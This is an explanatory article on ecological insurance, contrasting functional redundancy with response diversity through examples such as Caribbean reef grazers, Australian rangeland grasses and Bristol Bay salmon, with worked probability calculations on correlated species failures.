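# Response diversity and functional redundancy as two sources of ecological insurance

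## Functional groups, disturbance and the idea of biological insurance

Ecological insurance is the protection of an ecosystem function against change. It arises when some species keep the function going while others decline. Ecologists trace it to two properties of a community of species. Functional redundancy is the number of species that do the same job, or the degree to which species overlap in what they do. Response diversity, which Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues defined in 2003, is the variety of reactions to an environmental change among species that contribute to the same function. In the decade before that, ecologists argued mainly about redundancy. Some thought an ecosystem with several species in one role could do without a few of them, while others thought it needed them in reserve.

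On coral reefs, for example, corals and seaweeds (large algae) compete for the same hard surfaces. Several species of fish graze the algae, which keeps space open for young corals. After a storm or disease has killed coral, coral larvae can settle on the bare surfaces if this grazing continues, but seaweed may cover the surfaces first if it stops.

### The job and the species that do it

An ecosystem function is a biological process that keeps an ecosystem working, such as plant growth, pollination or decay. *Effects of Biodiversity on Ecosystem Functioning* (Hooper, Chapin and colleagues, 2005), a consensus report for the Ecological Society of America, uses a broader term, "ecosystem functioning", which covers stocks of material such as carbon, the rates at which material and energy move between those stocks, and the goods and services that people get from ecosystems. On the reef, the function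 is grazing, which a diver could measure as a rate, such as the weight of algae that fish remove from a square metre in a day.

The species that do the same job in an ecosystem form a functional group. Examples include pollinators, nitrogen fixers, seed dispersers, decomposers and the algae-eating fishes of a reef. The boundaries between groups are partly a matter of choice. Hooper and colleagues point out that the effects of species usually fall along a continuous gradient, and that a grouping that suits one function may not suit another.

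*Regime Shifts, Resilience, and Biodiversity in Ecosystem Management* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2004) divides the plant-eating fishes of coral reefs into three functional groups. Bioeroders remove dead coral and expose solid rock on which new corals can settle. Grazers remove the seaweed that would otherwise shade and overgrow coral. Scrapers crop the surface so closely that they remove sediment as well as algae, and without them a turf develops that traps sediment and smothers young corals. A reef with ten species of grazer and no scrapers is therefore vulnerable to this turf, even though a count of "herbivores" would make it look well supplied. Species may overlap even less than these groups suggest. *Intestinal microbes*, a study of Caribbean plant-eaters, found little overlap in which algae the species eat and where they feed. The number of species in a functional group is best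 read as an upper limit on how many can substitute for one another.

Suppose that five fish species each remove 20 kilograms of algae a week from a reef, and that corals do not decline as long as the total stays at 80 kilograms or more. The reef has spare capacity, so if one species disappears, the other four still remove enough algae even if their feeding and numbers stay the same. If a second species disappears, the total drops to 60 kilograms, and the corals decline unless the three remaining species each remove about 27 kilograms, by eating more or by becoming more numerous. This is functional compensation, in which other species take over the function of a declining one. Redundancy describes the community at one moment, whereas compensation takes time and can fail.

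Kuempel and Altieri (2017), in *The emergent role of small-bodied herbivores in pre-empting phase shifts*, describe what looks like a real case of biological insurance in the Bocas del Toro archipelago on the Caribbean coast of Panama. Fishing had thinned out the large parrotfishes there, and a disease had all but eliminated the long-spined sea urchin, once a dominant grazer. An episode of low oxygen then killed more than 90% of the coral on some reefs. Seaweed covered only 2.6% of the bottom on average across 12 sites, although dead coral covered about a quarter and seaweed would have been expected to take over. A small urchin and a small parrotfish, both minor members of the functional group elsewhere, made up almost 94% of the weight of plant-eating animals. The disease had spared this urchin, and fishers do not target a parrotfish that small.

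Cage experiments support the idea that these animals held the seaweed back. Where cages kept all plant-eaters out, algae grew to 20 times the weight of those on open surfaces. Where the mesh let in only small plant-eaters, they ate more than 90% of the available algae.

How the small species came to do the grazing is less certain. Kuempel and Altieri surveyed the reefs after the large grazers had gone, so they could not observe whether the small species increased, and earlier work suggests that the same urchin may have been common in the area long before. They propose that compensation came some 30 years after the urchin disease, which would be a long time for a reef to go without it. Compensation in one function also does not guarantee compensation in another. On Kenyan reefs, a related urchin removed algae as effectively as fish did, but live coral declined as the urchin's numbers rose.

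### Three kinds of change

Whether a substitute is useful depends on how conditions have changed. Conditions may fluctuate around a stable long-run average, as when the water is warmer one year and cooler the next, and fish numbers rise and fall with it. They may also undergo a lasting shift in one direction, as when the sea warms over decades or a growing town sends more nutrients onto the reef every year. A pulse disturbance is an abrupt, short-lived change such as a heatwave, flood or cyclone.

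The role of a redundant species depends on the type of disturbance. When conditions fluctuate, one grazer has to compensate for another in a bad year, but the other may resume its role the next year. When conditions change for good, the first grazer has to replace the other permanently. After a cyclone, it has to be present and feeding during the months when seaweed could grow over the bare surfaces.

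The categories overlap in practice. Oliver, Heard and colleagues (2015), in *Biodiversity and resilience of ecosystem functions*, describe climate change as a series of short extremes on top of long-term warming. They also treat disease as a change with a rapid onset, separate from passing shocks such as drought. The Caribbean urchin disease, for example, struck suddenly, but the urchins did not soon return, so it amounted to a lasting shift for the reef.

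The same functional group can gain from one kind of change and lose from another. *Post-Disturbance Stability of Fish Assemblages Measured at Coarse Taxonomic Resolution Masks Change at Finer Scales* compared fish counts from 2011 and 2015, before and after a cyclone, and found that grazing fishes tended to benefit, while coral-eaters and small plankton-eaters declined at most sites. Grazers increased where live coral had declined, perhaps because dead coral gives algae somewhere to grow. Sustained fishing reduces grazers, taking the large ones first. Describing a reef as insured therefore makes little sense without naming the change it is insured against.

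### Two meanings of resilience

Ecologists call the capacity to cope with change resilience, but they use the word in two senses that can lead to opposite judgements of the same ecosystem. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling separated the two in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973), which contrasted an engineer's interest in constant performance with the question of whether a system persists through repeated unexpected events. He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with faster return and smaller fluctuations meaning greater stability. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still persist.

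Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks conifers in eastern Canada. It is very rare between outbreaks, but during an outbreak it destroys the balsam fir in mature forests and leaves most of the spruce and all the birch, which the fir had been crowding out. Young fir then grows back, and the cycle starts again. These wide swings in numbers make the system highly unstable, yet the insect and all three kinds of tree have persisted through six outbreaks since the early 1700s. He concluded that this instability made the forest resilient.

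Holling later changed his terms, which causes some confusion. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) used "engineering resilience" for resistance near an equilibrium and the speed of return to it, roughly what he had earlier called stability. He used "ecological resilience" for the amount of disturbance that a system can absorb before it changes into a different state, controlled by different processes. If the system is pictured as a ball in a valley, engineering resilience is how hard the ball is to move and how quickly it rolls back to the bottom, while ecological resilience is how hard a push it can take before it crosses the ridge into the next valley. The valley can also become shallower over time, so that a once harmless push eventually carries the ball over the ridge.

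Either coral or seaweed can dominate a reef, and the mix of grazers helps determine how easily the reef shifts from one state to the other. In the model behind *Herbivore community function shapes resilience and bistability of coral reefs*, the relative abundance of the herbivore groups could alter the reef's resilience and even whether it had two alternative states.

Folke and colleagues describe a cautionary case from the Caribbean, where overfishing removed plant-eating fishes and sea urchins then multiplied and took over the grazing. This functional compensation kept coral dominant. But most of the grazing now depended on the urchins, and their crowding may have contributed to the disease that later cut their numbers about a hundredfold. Seaweed then spread, and the reefs were still in that state when Folke and colleagues wrote two decades later. Coral cover alone would have given little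 warning, because the reefs had lost ecological resilience before the disease, while coral was still dominant.

Ecological insurance protects a function rather than a particular set of species. Oliver and colleagues define the resilience of a function as the degree to which it resists or quickly recovers from a disturbance and so stays above a level that society finds acceptable. By this definition, a reef could have all its grazing species replaced by others and still count as resilient, provided that grazing continued. Conservationists who care about the species themselves will want more than this kind of resilience.

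### Expendable species or useful spares

The argument over redundancy began when Walker (1992), in *Biodiversity and Ecological Redundancy*, asked which species conservationists should protect when they lack the means to protect them all. He proposed sorting species into functional groups, working out how much redundancy each group contains, and giving priority to the groups with little or none. On a reef, for example, the only species of scraper would take priority over any one of ten species of grazer.

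A tenth species of grazer would then be the lowest priority for conservation. ConservationBytes' *Classics* (2009), a blog account of the paper, presents Walker as recommending an end to programmes that restore functionally redundant species. It also warns that the wrong choice could set off a cascade of extinctions. Eisenhauer, Hines and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsidering functional redundancy in biodiversity research*, trace the "redundancy hypothesis" to Walker and to a 1993 chapter by the ecologists John Lawton and Valerie Brown. In its strict form, the hypothesis holds that the number of species in a functional group does not matter as long as the group maintains its total biomass.

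Walker's own view was milder. He regarded protecting ecosystem function as the best way to minimise species loss. In 1998 he and Paul Ehrlich wrote that redundancy contributes to resilience but does not mean an ecosystem can lose any species without harm.

Some experiments supported the case for expendability. Hooper and colleagues report that in some experiments with grassland plants, productivity rose with the first few species and then levelled off, generally at five to ten, so further species seemed to add nothing. Eisenhauer and colleagues object that most of the early experiments were short and measured a single function, usually plant growth. In longer experiments the curve kept rising, in some cases almost in a straight line. Wellnitz and Poff raise a related difficulty in *Functional redundancy in heterogeneous environments*, which is that species may appear to do the same job only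 under a restricted set of conditions.

Loreau (2004) also raised a theoretical objection in *Does functional redundancy exist?*, using the standard Lotka–Volterra model of competition, in which the growth of each species slows as its own numbers and those of its competitors rise. Two species coexist stably in this model only if each restrains its own growth more than it restrains the other's. Perfect substitutes fail that condition because an extra individual of either species has the same effect on both. Strict redundancy should therefore not last in a constant environment. Loreau allowed that it might last in a variable one, and that a weaker form of redundancy is compatible with coexistence. Coexisting grazers could therefore still be similar enough to cover for each other.

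In 1998, Shahid Naeem instead applied the engineering concept of reliability, the probability that a system delivers a consistent level of performance over a given period. A ship that needs only one pump on an ordinary day carries a second in case the first breaks. By this reasoning, the flat part of the curve in the plant experiments represents a reserve, and experiments under steady conditions are poorly suited to measuring its value. Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau developed a mathematical model of the insurance idea in 1999.

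Ecologists still disagree about the term "functional redundancy". Eisenhauer and colleagues would replace it with "functional similarity", because "redundant" means unnecessary in everyday speech. In *On the uniqueness of functional redundancy*, Fischer and de Bello (2023) reply that the concept captures a fundamental dimension of biodiversity, but concede that it is still puzzling to define and measure.

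On average, redundant species do seem to help. *Does functional redundancy affect ecological stability and resilience?* pooled 32 studies and found a positive mean correlation between redundancy and measures of stability or resilience. An average can hide failures, however. *Retention of Habitat Complexity Minimizes Disassembly of Reef Fish Communities following Disturbance* reports that on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, fourteen species of plant-eating fish declined by half or more on reefs that had lost much of their physical structure, while only one did so on undamaged comparison reefs. In Panama, two small species had been enough to control the seaweed. The number of species in the functional group does not by itself explain the difference, and the redundancy debate had not settled what other conditions redundant species must meet to help.

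## The 2003 distinction between doing the same job and reacting differently

According to Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003), in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, redundant species protect a function if they react differently to environmental change. They defined response diversity as the "diversity of responses to environmental change among species contributing to the same ecosystem function" and regarded it as critical to resilience.

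Suppose five species of grazing fish live on a reef. A heatwave might kill one species and spare four, or it might kill all five. The reef starts with the same functional redundancy either way, but grazing continues only if the species differ in heat tolerance. Response diversity also depends on the type of change. The same five species could differ widely in heat tolerance but be equally easy to trap, so fishing could remove them all.

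Chapin, Walker and colleagues had anticipated this idea in 1997. In *Biotic Control over the Functioning of Ecosystems*, they argued that ecosystem processes are more stable when functionally similar species differ in their sensitivity to the environment. They added that an ecosystem is more vulnerable when species with different functions differ in sensitivity. For example, if a reef's only scraper tolerates heat less well than its grazers, a heatwave can end the scraping while the grazing continues.

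Elmqvist and colleagues considered response diversity particularly important for renewal and reorganisation, the period after a disturbance when the surviving species influence what grows back. Overstory's *Biodiversity*, an article on managing farmed and logged landscapes, quotes their view that response diversity also insures a system against "the failure of management actions and policies based on incomplete understanding". Managers who do not know what the next disturbance will be have more reason to keep species with a range of tolerances than managers who know it will be a drought and can favour drought-tolerant species.

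### Seeds, grass, dead leaves and algae

Elmqvist and colleagues illustrated the idea with seed dispersers in tropical forests, rangeland plants, freshwater detritivores and coral reef grazers.

Folke and colleagues describe how flying foxes, which are large fruit-eating bats, help tropical forests regrow after hurricanes and fires by bringing in seeds from the surrounding land. The 2003 paper cites research on how cyclones affected flying foxes in Samoa, how primates and hornbills differ in the resources they use, and how poaching alters mammal numbers and seed dispersal. If poachers wipe out a forest's large mammals, birds and bats may still spread seeds, whereas a cyclone may harm the bats more. Animals that eat different fruits can only partly replace one another, because a hornbill cannot spread the seeds of a fruit that only monkeys eat.

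Detritivores are animals that eat dead plant matter, such as the insect larvae that break down fallen leaves in a stream. The 2003 paper cites research on how acidification, one of the changes that matter to them, affects invertebrates in headwater streams. If acid water kills the sensitive species, the leaves keep breaking down at the same rate only if tolerant species eat more of them.

In rangelands, the function is the growth of plants that livestock can eat. Rainfall and grazing pressure vary, and Folke and colleagues describe semi-arid rangelands where each of the less common plants copes with a different combination of the two. These species replace one another over time, so the land keeps producing. A rancher seeking the highest yield this year would see little use for most of them.

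Reef grazers operate over areas of different sizes. Amphipods (small crustaceans) and sea urchins graze over centimetres, while green turtles connect reefs thousands of kilometres apart. Folke and colleagues argue that these differences in scale reduce competition among the grazers and sustain grazing under a wider range of conditions. For example, a disturbance that kills the urchins in one bay may not affect a turtle that arrives from elsewhere.

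Nyström (2006), in *Redundancy and Response Diversity of Functional Groups*, extended the analysis from grazers to two other groups, the corals that build the reef and the zooxanthellae, the microscopic algae that live inside those corals. He treated redundancy and response diversity as interacting within each group. Insurance in one group does not protect another, so a reef with varied grazers can still lose its corals if all the corals react badly to the same heatwave.

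Response diversity can also exist within a single species. Sockeye salmon in the rivers and lakes of Bristol Bay, Alaska, form several hundred separate spawning populations, each adapted to local conditions. Folke and colleagues report that populations which produced few fish under one climate became major producers under another, and the total catchable stock held up. Protecting only the populations that were most productive at the time would have risked losing the ones the fishery later needed.

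### Real and apparent redundancy

Folke and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the 2003 paper, later separated real redundancy from apparent redundancy. Redundancy is real when adding more species to a functional group does not improve the system's performance. It is only apparent when species do the same job but respond differently to change, because they may not remain interchangeable. Folke and colleagues conclude that a set of redundant species with no response diversity adds nothing to the insurance value of biodiversity.

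The labels are a little confusing, since apparent redundancy is the more useful kind, but the distinction explains why the earlier debate was so hard to settle. In a year of steady conditions, a rangeland with ten interchangeable grasses could produce as much forage as one with ten grasses of differing drought tolerance. An experiment that removed half the species from each might find no loss in either. Only a drought, or prior knowledge of what each grass tolerates, would reveal the difference.

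The conclusion about insurance value is also narrow, and is best read as a claim about severe changes, in which spare capacity disappears along with everything else. Extra species may add to the total grazing on a reef, and the surplus can then absorb a modest decline even if every species declines together. Folke and colleagues exclude this benefit by defining truly redundant species as ones that do not raise performance.

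### Grazing in acidified lakes

Acidified lakes offer a simple example of substitution. The function is the grazing of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) by zooplankton (tiny drifting animals), and the disturbance is a fall in pH, meaning the water becomes more acidic. Folke and colleagues, citing a 1995 study by Frost and colleagues, report that zooplankton species more tolerant of low pH sustained the grazing under acidic conditions.

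To recognise functional compensation in such a lake, researchers need to record both the species and the total amount of grazing. Total grazing might change little even when the species records alone could make the lake appear to be in serious trouble.

It also matters which total the observer records. Mori, Furukawa and Sasaki (2013), in *Response diversity determines the resilience of ecosystems to environmental change*, distinguish functional compensation from density compensation, in which the total number or biomass of organisms stays level after some species disappear. A lake could have as many zooplankton as before but less grazing if the newcomers ate less or ate different algae, or fewer zooplankton but the same amount of grazing if the survivors ate more.

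The insurance in this example is against acidity. The same zooplankton might all react alike to a warmer lake or a new predator, and one could not tell this from their tolerance of acid.

### Minor grasses in an Australian rangeland

The rangeland example rests on more detailed data. In most communities, a few species make up most of the biomass, while the majority are scarce. Walker, Kinzig and Langridge (1999), in *Plant attribute diversity, resilience, and ecosystem function*, proposed that many of the scarce species function like the dominant ones but differ in how well they cope with stress and disturbance. When conditions change and a dominant species declines, a scarce species with a similar function can take its place.

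They tested the proposal on the grasses and grass-like plants of a lightly grazed site and a heavily grazed site in Australia. The functions of interest were flows of carbon and water. For each species they assigned values to five attributes that influence those flows:

- height
- biomass
- specific leaf area, which is the area of a leaf relative to its dry weight
- longevity
- the quality of the leaf litter

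They then calculated how far apart each pair of species was. If a₁ to a₅ are the attribute values of one species and b₁ to b₅ those of another, the distance between them is

d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₅ − b₅)²]

This is the ordinary formula for the distance between two points, extended to five dimensions. Two species with the same value for every attribute have a distance of zero, and the researchers treated species close together as functionally similar.

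At the lightly grazed site, the dominant species were less similar in function than the average pair of species in the community. Functionally similar species also tended to be further apart in abundance rank. The species most similar to a dominant grass was therefore likely to be scarce, as the proposal requires.

The researchers compared the two sites to test whether the scarce species fill in for others. If the hypothesis was right, certain minor species at the lightly grazed site should have been more abundant at the heavily grazed one. Two of three were, or three of four, depending on the test used.

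These numbers fit the hypothesis, but they are too small to be strong evidence for it. If each species had an even chance of being more abundant at the heavily grazed site, at least two out of three would be more abundant there half the time, and at least three out of four about 31% of the time. The two sites may also have differed in ways other than grazing. The pattern of similarity at the lightly grazed site is better supported, although it shows only that possible substitutes were present.

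Species that could substitute for a lost one do not always make up for its loss. *The role of dominant species in community organization and aboveground production* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the dominant species from two North American grasslands. By 2011, the remaining species had fully made up for the lost plant growth in the Great Plains grassland, where the dominant species was the grass *Bouteloua gracilis*, but those in the Chihuahuan Desert grassland did not fully do so during the experiment. Subordinate grasses provided most of the compensating growth in both grasslands.

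An experiment that removes one species and leaves the rest alone tests only part of the 2003 argument, because it ensures that the other species survive. A drought or a herd of cattle affects all of them at once, and response diversity concerns how the substitutes respond to that shared pressure.

A grassland in Inner Mongolia is more informative here, because the whole community experienced the same change. *Long term prevention of disturbance induces the collapse of a dominant species* reports what happened after fire and grazing stopped. The dominant grass, *Leymus chinensis*, held its position for 21 years and then lost it within a year or two, yet plant growth above ground barely declined. A 20-year study would have missed both the collapse and the other species' compensation for it. Those species evidently did not react to the lack of disturbance as *L. chinensis* did.

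### What the Caribbean reefs lost

In the Caribbean, the long-spined sea urchin took over from the overfished plant-eating fishes and reached densities of up to 71 animals per square metre in places, according to *Lack of recovery of the long-spined sea urchin Diadema antillarum*. This substitution failed when a disease specific to that species broke out in Panama in January 1983, spread over 3.5 million square kilometres within a year and killed 87–100% of the urchins in many places.

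In most of the region, no other grazer took over this time. According to *Factors constraining natural recovery of Diadema antillarum following a mass die-off*, fishes were the only other abundant plant-eaters, and fishing had already reduced them too much for them to replace the lost grazing.

The best-known consequences occurred in Jamaica. Hughes (1994), in *Catastrophes, phase-shifts, and large-scale degradation of a Caribbean coral-reef*, reported that coral cover there fell from more than 50% in the late 1970s to less than 5%. Seaweed, which had typically covered less than 10% of the bottom before the decline, came to dominate the reefs.

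In an exchange published as *Coral-reef catastrophe* (Hodgson, Ogden and Hughes), critics of the Jamaican study pointed out that a hurricane in 1980 had started the coral's rapid decline before the urchins died. They also objected that the monitoring appeared to have left out at least one potentially important cause. A coral disease that struck at about the same time as the urchin disease killed up to 99% of some populations of *Acropora*, a major group of reef-building corals. The loss of the urchins' grazing therefore better explains why coral failed to return than why it died.

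Before heavy fishing, the reefs' grazers had useful response diversity. Fishing reduced the fishes but not the urchins, which multiplied, and the later disease attacked the urchins but not the fishes, so each group could in principle have covered for the other. By the time the disease arrived, however, fishing had left one urchin species to do most of the grazing. This loss of redundancy was also a loss of response diversity, because a function that depends on one species has no others to respond differently.

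Fishing therefore reduced both redundancy and response diversity. Redundancy fell because fewer grazers could still do the job in quantity, and response diversity fell because the grazers that fishing removed were the ones the disease would have spared. A list of species might not have shown either loss, since fishing can make a fish too scarce to graze much without eliminating it from the region.

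Some researchers think that the Caribbean had little redundancy even before people fished its reefs heavily. *The ecological importance of habitat complexity to the Caribbean coral reef herbivore* reports that the region has only 28% of the fish diversity and 14% of the coral diversity of the Indo-Pacific. *Comparison of feeding preferences of herbivorous fishes and the sea urchin* notes that other researchers have named low redundancy among plant-eaters as a primary cause of the low resilience of Caribbean reefs. Even if this is right, fishing still matters, because a region that starts with few substitutes can lose fewer species before its reefs depend on one.

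On some reefs in Panama, a small urchin and a small parrotfish controlled the seaweed, which suggests that some insurance remained. Kuempel and Altieri attribute this to functional redundancy, but it fits response diversity at least as well, because each small grazer had escaped the pressure that reduced its larger counterpart. They also caution that the same substitution may not happen on many well-studied Caribbean reefs, where waves and currents are stronger.

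The long-spined urchin has recovered slowly. *A scuticociliate causes mass mortality of Diadema antillarum in the Caribbean Sea* cites an estimate that its density was about 12% of the original level after 30 years. A second mass die-off struck in 2022. Researchers traced it to a scuticociliate, a single-celled organism, but never established what had caused the first. During the following year, observers reported similar deaths among related urchins in the Mediterranean and elsewhere. If closely related species are vulnerable to the same disease, having several of them protects a reef less than their number suggests.

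The Caribbean case cannot be used to separate the effects of redundancy and response diversity, because the two declined together. The same problem arises with kelp forests, underwater stands of large brown seaweed that sea urchins can strip bare unless predators control the urchins. In Alaska and the western North Atlantic, where few species prey on urchins, Folke and colleagues report rapid, frequent and widespread shifts between kelp and urchins, many of them long-lasting. In southern California, where predators, plant-eaters and kelps are more diverse, deforestation has been rare or patchy, and short-lived. Folke and colleagues suggest that redundancy and response diversity may both contribute to this resilience. The comparison cannot show how much each contributes, because the Californian forests have more species and, presumably, a more varied mix of them.

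### Seven functional groups under pressure

Mori and colleagues separate the two properties with a diagram of seven imaginary functional groups. Each group contains species that do the same job, and the number of species in a group is its redundancy. The species also differ in whether their vulnerability to an environmental pressure is high, medium or low. The diagram ranks the groups by redundancy, with groups 1 and 7 at opposite ends. The pressure then increases in stages.

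| Level of pressure | Species that go extinct | Groups that disappear | Groups that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Those with high vulnerability | 2 and 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 |
| Moderate | Those with medium vulnerability as well | 3, 4 and 5 | 1 and 7 |

Groups 2 and 6 are near opposite ends of the redundancy ranking, but they disappear at the same time because all their members are highly vulnerable. The least redundant of the seven groups outlasts five others because it contains a highly tolerant species. A conservation plan that prioritized the groups with the fewest species, as Walker proposed in 1992, would direct effort towards a group in little danger and away from a larger one about to disappear.

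The diagram's species are hypothetical, so it shows only that such a mismatch is possible. Fieldwork is needed to find out how often real groups resemble group 2 or group 6. In the diagram, a group also counts as present as long as one of its species survives. On a real reef, one surviving grazer species might remove too little algae to keep the seaweed down, and the number of surviving species would then matter.

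The diagram is also limited because it shows only one scale of vulnerability. Under one known pressure, a group survives if its most tolerant member does, and the best group would consist entirely of tolerant species, with very little response diversity to that pressure. Response diversity becomes valuable when the next pressure is unknown, or when species that tolerate one pressure tend to be vulnerable to another. The long-spined urchin would have ranked among the most tolerant grazers in the Caribbean if fishing had been the only threat.

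### Three uses of the word "redundancy"

Ecologists who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether a given reef has redundant species, because they use "redundant" differently.

Folke et al. and Mori et al. define functional redundancy as the number of species that perform the same function or contribute to it in a similar way. This definition does not include how those species react to change, so a functional group can be highly redundant but poorly insured if they all react the same way.

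Oliver and colleagues include differing reactions in their definition of functional redundancy. Their glossary describes it as a tendency of species to perform similar functions, such that they can compensate for changes in one another's contributions. They write that it arises when species share similar effect traits, which determine what they do to the ecosystem, but differ in their response traits, which determine how they react to change. By this definition, ten grazing species that all die in the same heatwave provide little or no redundancy. Elsewhere in the article, Oliver and colleagues depart from this definition, writing that species with some redundancy make a function more resistant if they also respond differently, which treats the difference in response as an additional condition.

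Under the third usage, redundancy is rare. Mori and colleagues call this the "low redundancy" view and connect it with the work of Michel Loreau, who argued in 2004 that perfect substitutes should not coexist for long in a constant environment. In this view, a species that seems unnecessary one year may be essential in another. The number of species an ecosystem needs therefore grows as observers consider more years, places and functions.

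Mori and colleagues illustrate the point with an imaginary group of eight species that could all do the same job. In any one year, six are active and two are dormant, contributing nothing to the function. The dormant pair and the shares of the other six change from year to year, but the function stays steady. An observer who judged the species by their effect traits in a single year would call the two dormant ones redundant, though over a decade every species might turn out to have been needed at some point. Mori and colleagues stress that there is reason to keep all eight in either case, since dormant species can become active again when conditions change.

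The three usages can lead to contradictory descriptions of the same place. Two reefs might each have ten species of grazer. In hot years, every species declines on one reef, while on the other some decline and others thrive.

| Meaning of "redundancy" | The uniform reef | The varied reef |
|---|---|---|
| The number of species that do the same job | High redundancy, no response diversity to heat | High redundancy, high response diversity to heat |
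| Similar jobs combined with different responses | Little redundancy | High redundancy |
| Species that are unnecessary across all years, places and functions | Possibly high redundancy, unless the species differ in other ways | Little redundancy |

The varied reef is highly redundant by the glossary of Oliver and colleagues but hardly redundant under the "low redundancy" view. People who hold either view would agree that its grazing is well protected against heat.

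The combined definition of Oliver and colleagues suits managers, who need substitutes that will not fail along with the original species. But it makes the claim that redundancy protects functions partly true by definition, because species that would fail together no longer count as redundant. The "low redundancy" view helps prevent people from dismissing a species as unnecessary after a brief study, which was a danger in the debate over expendable species. However, if almost no species is ever redundant, the word cannot describe a reef's spare capacity at a particular time.

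Distinguishing the number of species from the variety of their responses requires more information, because researchers have to find out how each species reacts. But it lets them ask whether groups with more species have more varied responses, and whether the number or the variety does more to protect a function. Neither question can be stated clearly if one word covers both properties. Mori and colleagues also recommend that researchers who describe species as redundant state the environmental conditions they have in mind, which would remove much of the disagreement over the eight species.

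## Why species that fail together provide little insurance

How much insurance a group of species provides depends largely on the correlation between their fluctuations. A correlation of 1 means that two species rise and fall together, 0 means that their fluctuations are unrelated, and −1 means that one rises whenever the other falls.

### What ten similar species are worth

Suppose that n species graze a reef, that the amount of algae each removes varies from year to year with the same variance, s², and that the amounts removed by any two species have the same correlation, r. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a fluctuation.

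The variance of total grazing then has two parts. Each species contributes its own variance, which adds up to ns². Each species also fluctuates alongside n − 1 others, and each of these n(n − 1) pairings contributes rs². The total is therefore

variance of the total = ns² + n(n − 1)rs²

The average per species is the total divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by n²:

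variance of the average = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

If the species are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/n. Comparing the two expressions shows how many independent species would give the same steadiness:

effective number of independent species = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten species with a correlation of 0.8 stabilize their average as much as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent species would. Their average fluctuates only 9% less than a single species does. The average of two independent species would fluctuate 29% less, and the average of ten would fluctuate 68% less.

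When r is positive, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many species the reef has.

| Correlation | 2 species | 10 species | 100 species | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten species to a hundred adds less than a fifth of one independent species.

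Real correlations can be much lower than 0.8. Ecologists measure synchrony with the fraction [1 + (n − 1)r]/n, which is 1 when all species fluctuate in step and 0 when their fluctuations cancel out. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut, Connolly and He, 2012) cites a grassland experiment in which synchrony fell from about 0.55 with two species to about 0.1 with 60. That fits a constant correlation of about 0.1, which would make the 60 species equivalent to about nine independent ones. In another study, synchrony fell from about 0.6 with two species to 0.3 with eight, which fits a correlation of 0.2 and a ceiling of five independent species.

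Thibaut and colleagues report that in patches of boreal forest where species' fluctuations were strongly and positively correlated, both individual populations and the whole community fluctuated more in the more diverse patches. The species' fluctuations cancelled out so little that extra species could not make up for the greater instability of each population.

Negative correlations make a group of species steadier than the same number of independent ones. Ten species with an average correlation of −0.05 are as steady as about 18 independent species. But the average correlation for n species cannot go below −1/(n − 1), because more than two species cannot all move in opposite directions to one another. Two species can have a correlation of −1 and cancel each other out completely, whereas the lowest possible average for ten species is about −0.11.

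### When every species fails

Variance describes ordinary ups and downs, but the worst outcome for a reef may be a year in which no species grazes at all. If three grazing species each fail in 10% of years, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or once in a thousand years on average.

Now suppose that half of each species' risk comes from a common cause, a single event or shared dependency that makes several supposed backups fail together. In 5% of years, a heatwave fells all three. In the remaining years, each fails independently just often enough (about 5.3% of the time) to keep its overall risk at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

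0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

All three species fail together about once in 20 years, 50 times as often as they would if they failed independently. A second species still helps, since a reef with one species loses its grazing in 10% of years and a reef with two loses it in about 5.3%. Adding more species barely reduces the risk further. Even a hundred species would all fail in 5% of years if none of them could withstand the heatwave.

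Correlations between pairs of species do not determine how often all the species fail together. Suppose two reefs each have three species of grazer. On the first, heat, disease and fishing each strike in 5% of years, never in the same year, and each removes a different two of the three species. On the second, a heatwave removes all three in 5% of years, and each species fails alone in a further 5%. On both reefs, each species fails in 10% of years and any two fail together in 5%, so the correlations are identical. Yet the first reef always has a grazer left, while the second has none in 5% of years. To tell the reefs apart, an ecologist would have to know which species survive each event.

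Correlations between species can also rise in the worst conditions. Griffin, O'Gorman and colleagues point out in *Biodiversity and the stability of ecosystem functioning* that species may respond alike when a change is extreme relative to the range they tolerate. Water one degree warmer than usual might suit some grazers and harm others, while water five degrees warmer might kill them all. A low correlation over ordinary years is therefore weak evidence that species will respond differently to a severe heatwave.

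### Survivors and spare capacity

A species that survives a disturbance protects a function only if it can still perform that function on a large enough scale. *Functional traits, the phylogeny of function, and ecosystem service vulnerability* (Díaz, Purvis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of flying foxes on some Pacific islands. Hurricanes periodically reduce the bats' numbers so much that they disperse far fewer seeds of certain big-seeded trees, even though the bat population is in no danger.

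The same problem arises on the reef in the earlier example, where at least four species must keep grazing unless the survivors eat more or multiply. The table shows how often grazing would fall short if each species failed in 10% of years, first if the failures were independent and then if half of the risk came from a common cause.

| Number of grazing species | Years with too little grazing, independent failures | Years with too little grazing, common cause |
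|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

With five species, the reef can tolerate losing only one. Independent failures are then slightly worse than failures that coincide, because they are scattered across more years, and the reef loses too many species more often. If failures are independent, at least one grazer survives in all but one year in 100,000, but one grazer is far too few. With seven species, the reef can tolerate losing three, and independence cuts the risk of losing more than that from 5% to 0.3%.

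Insurance therefore needs both properties. Differences in response leave survivors, and spare capacity lets them carry the load.

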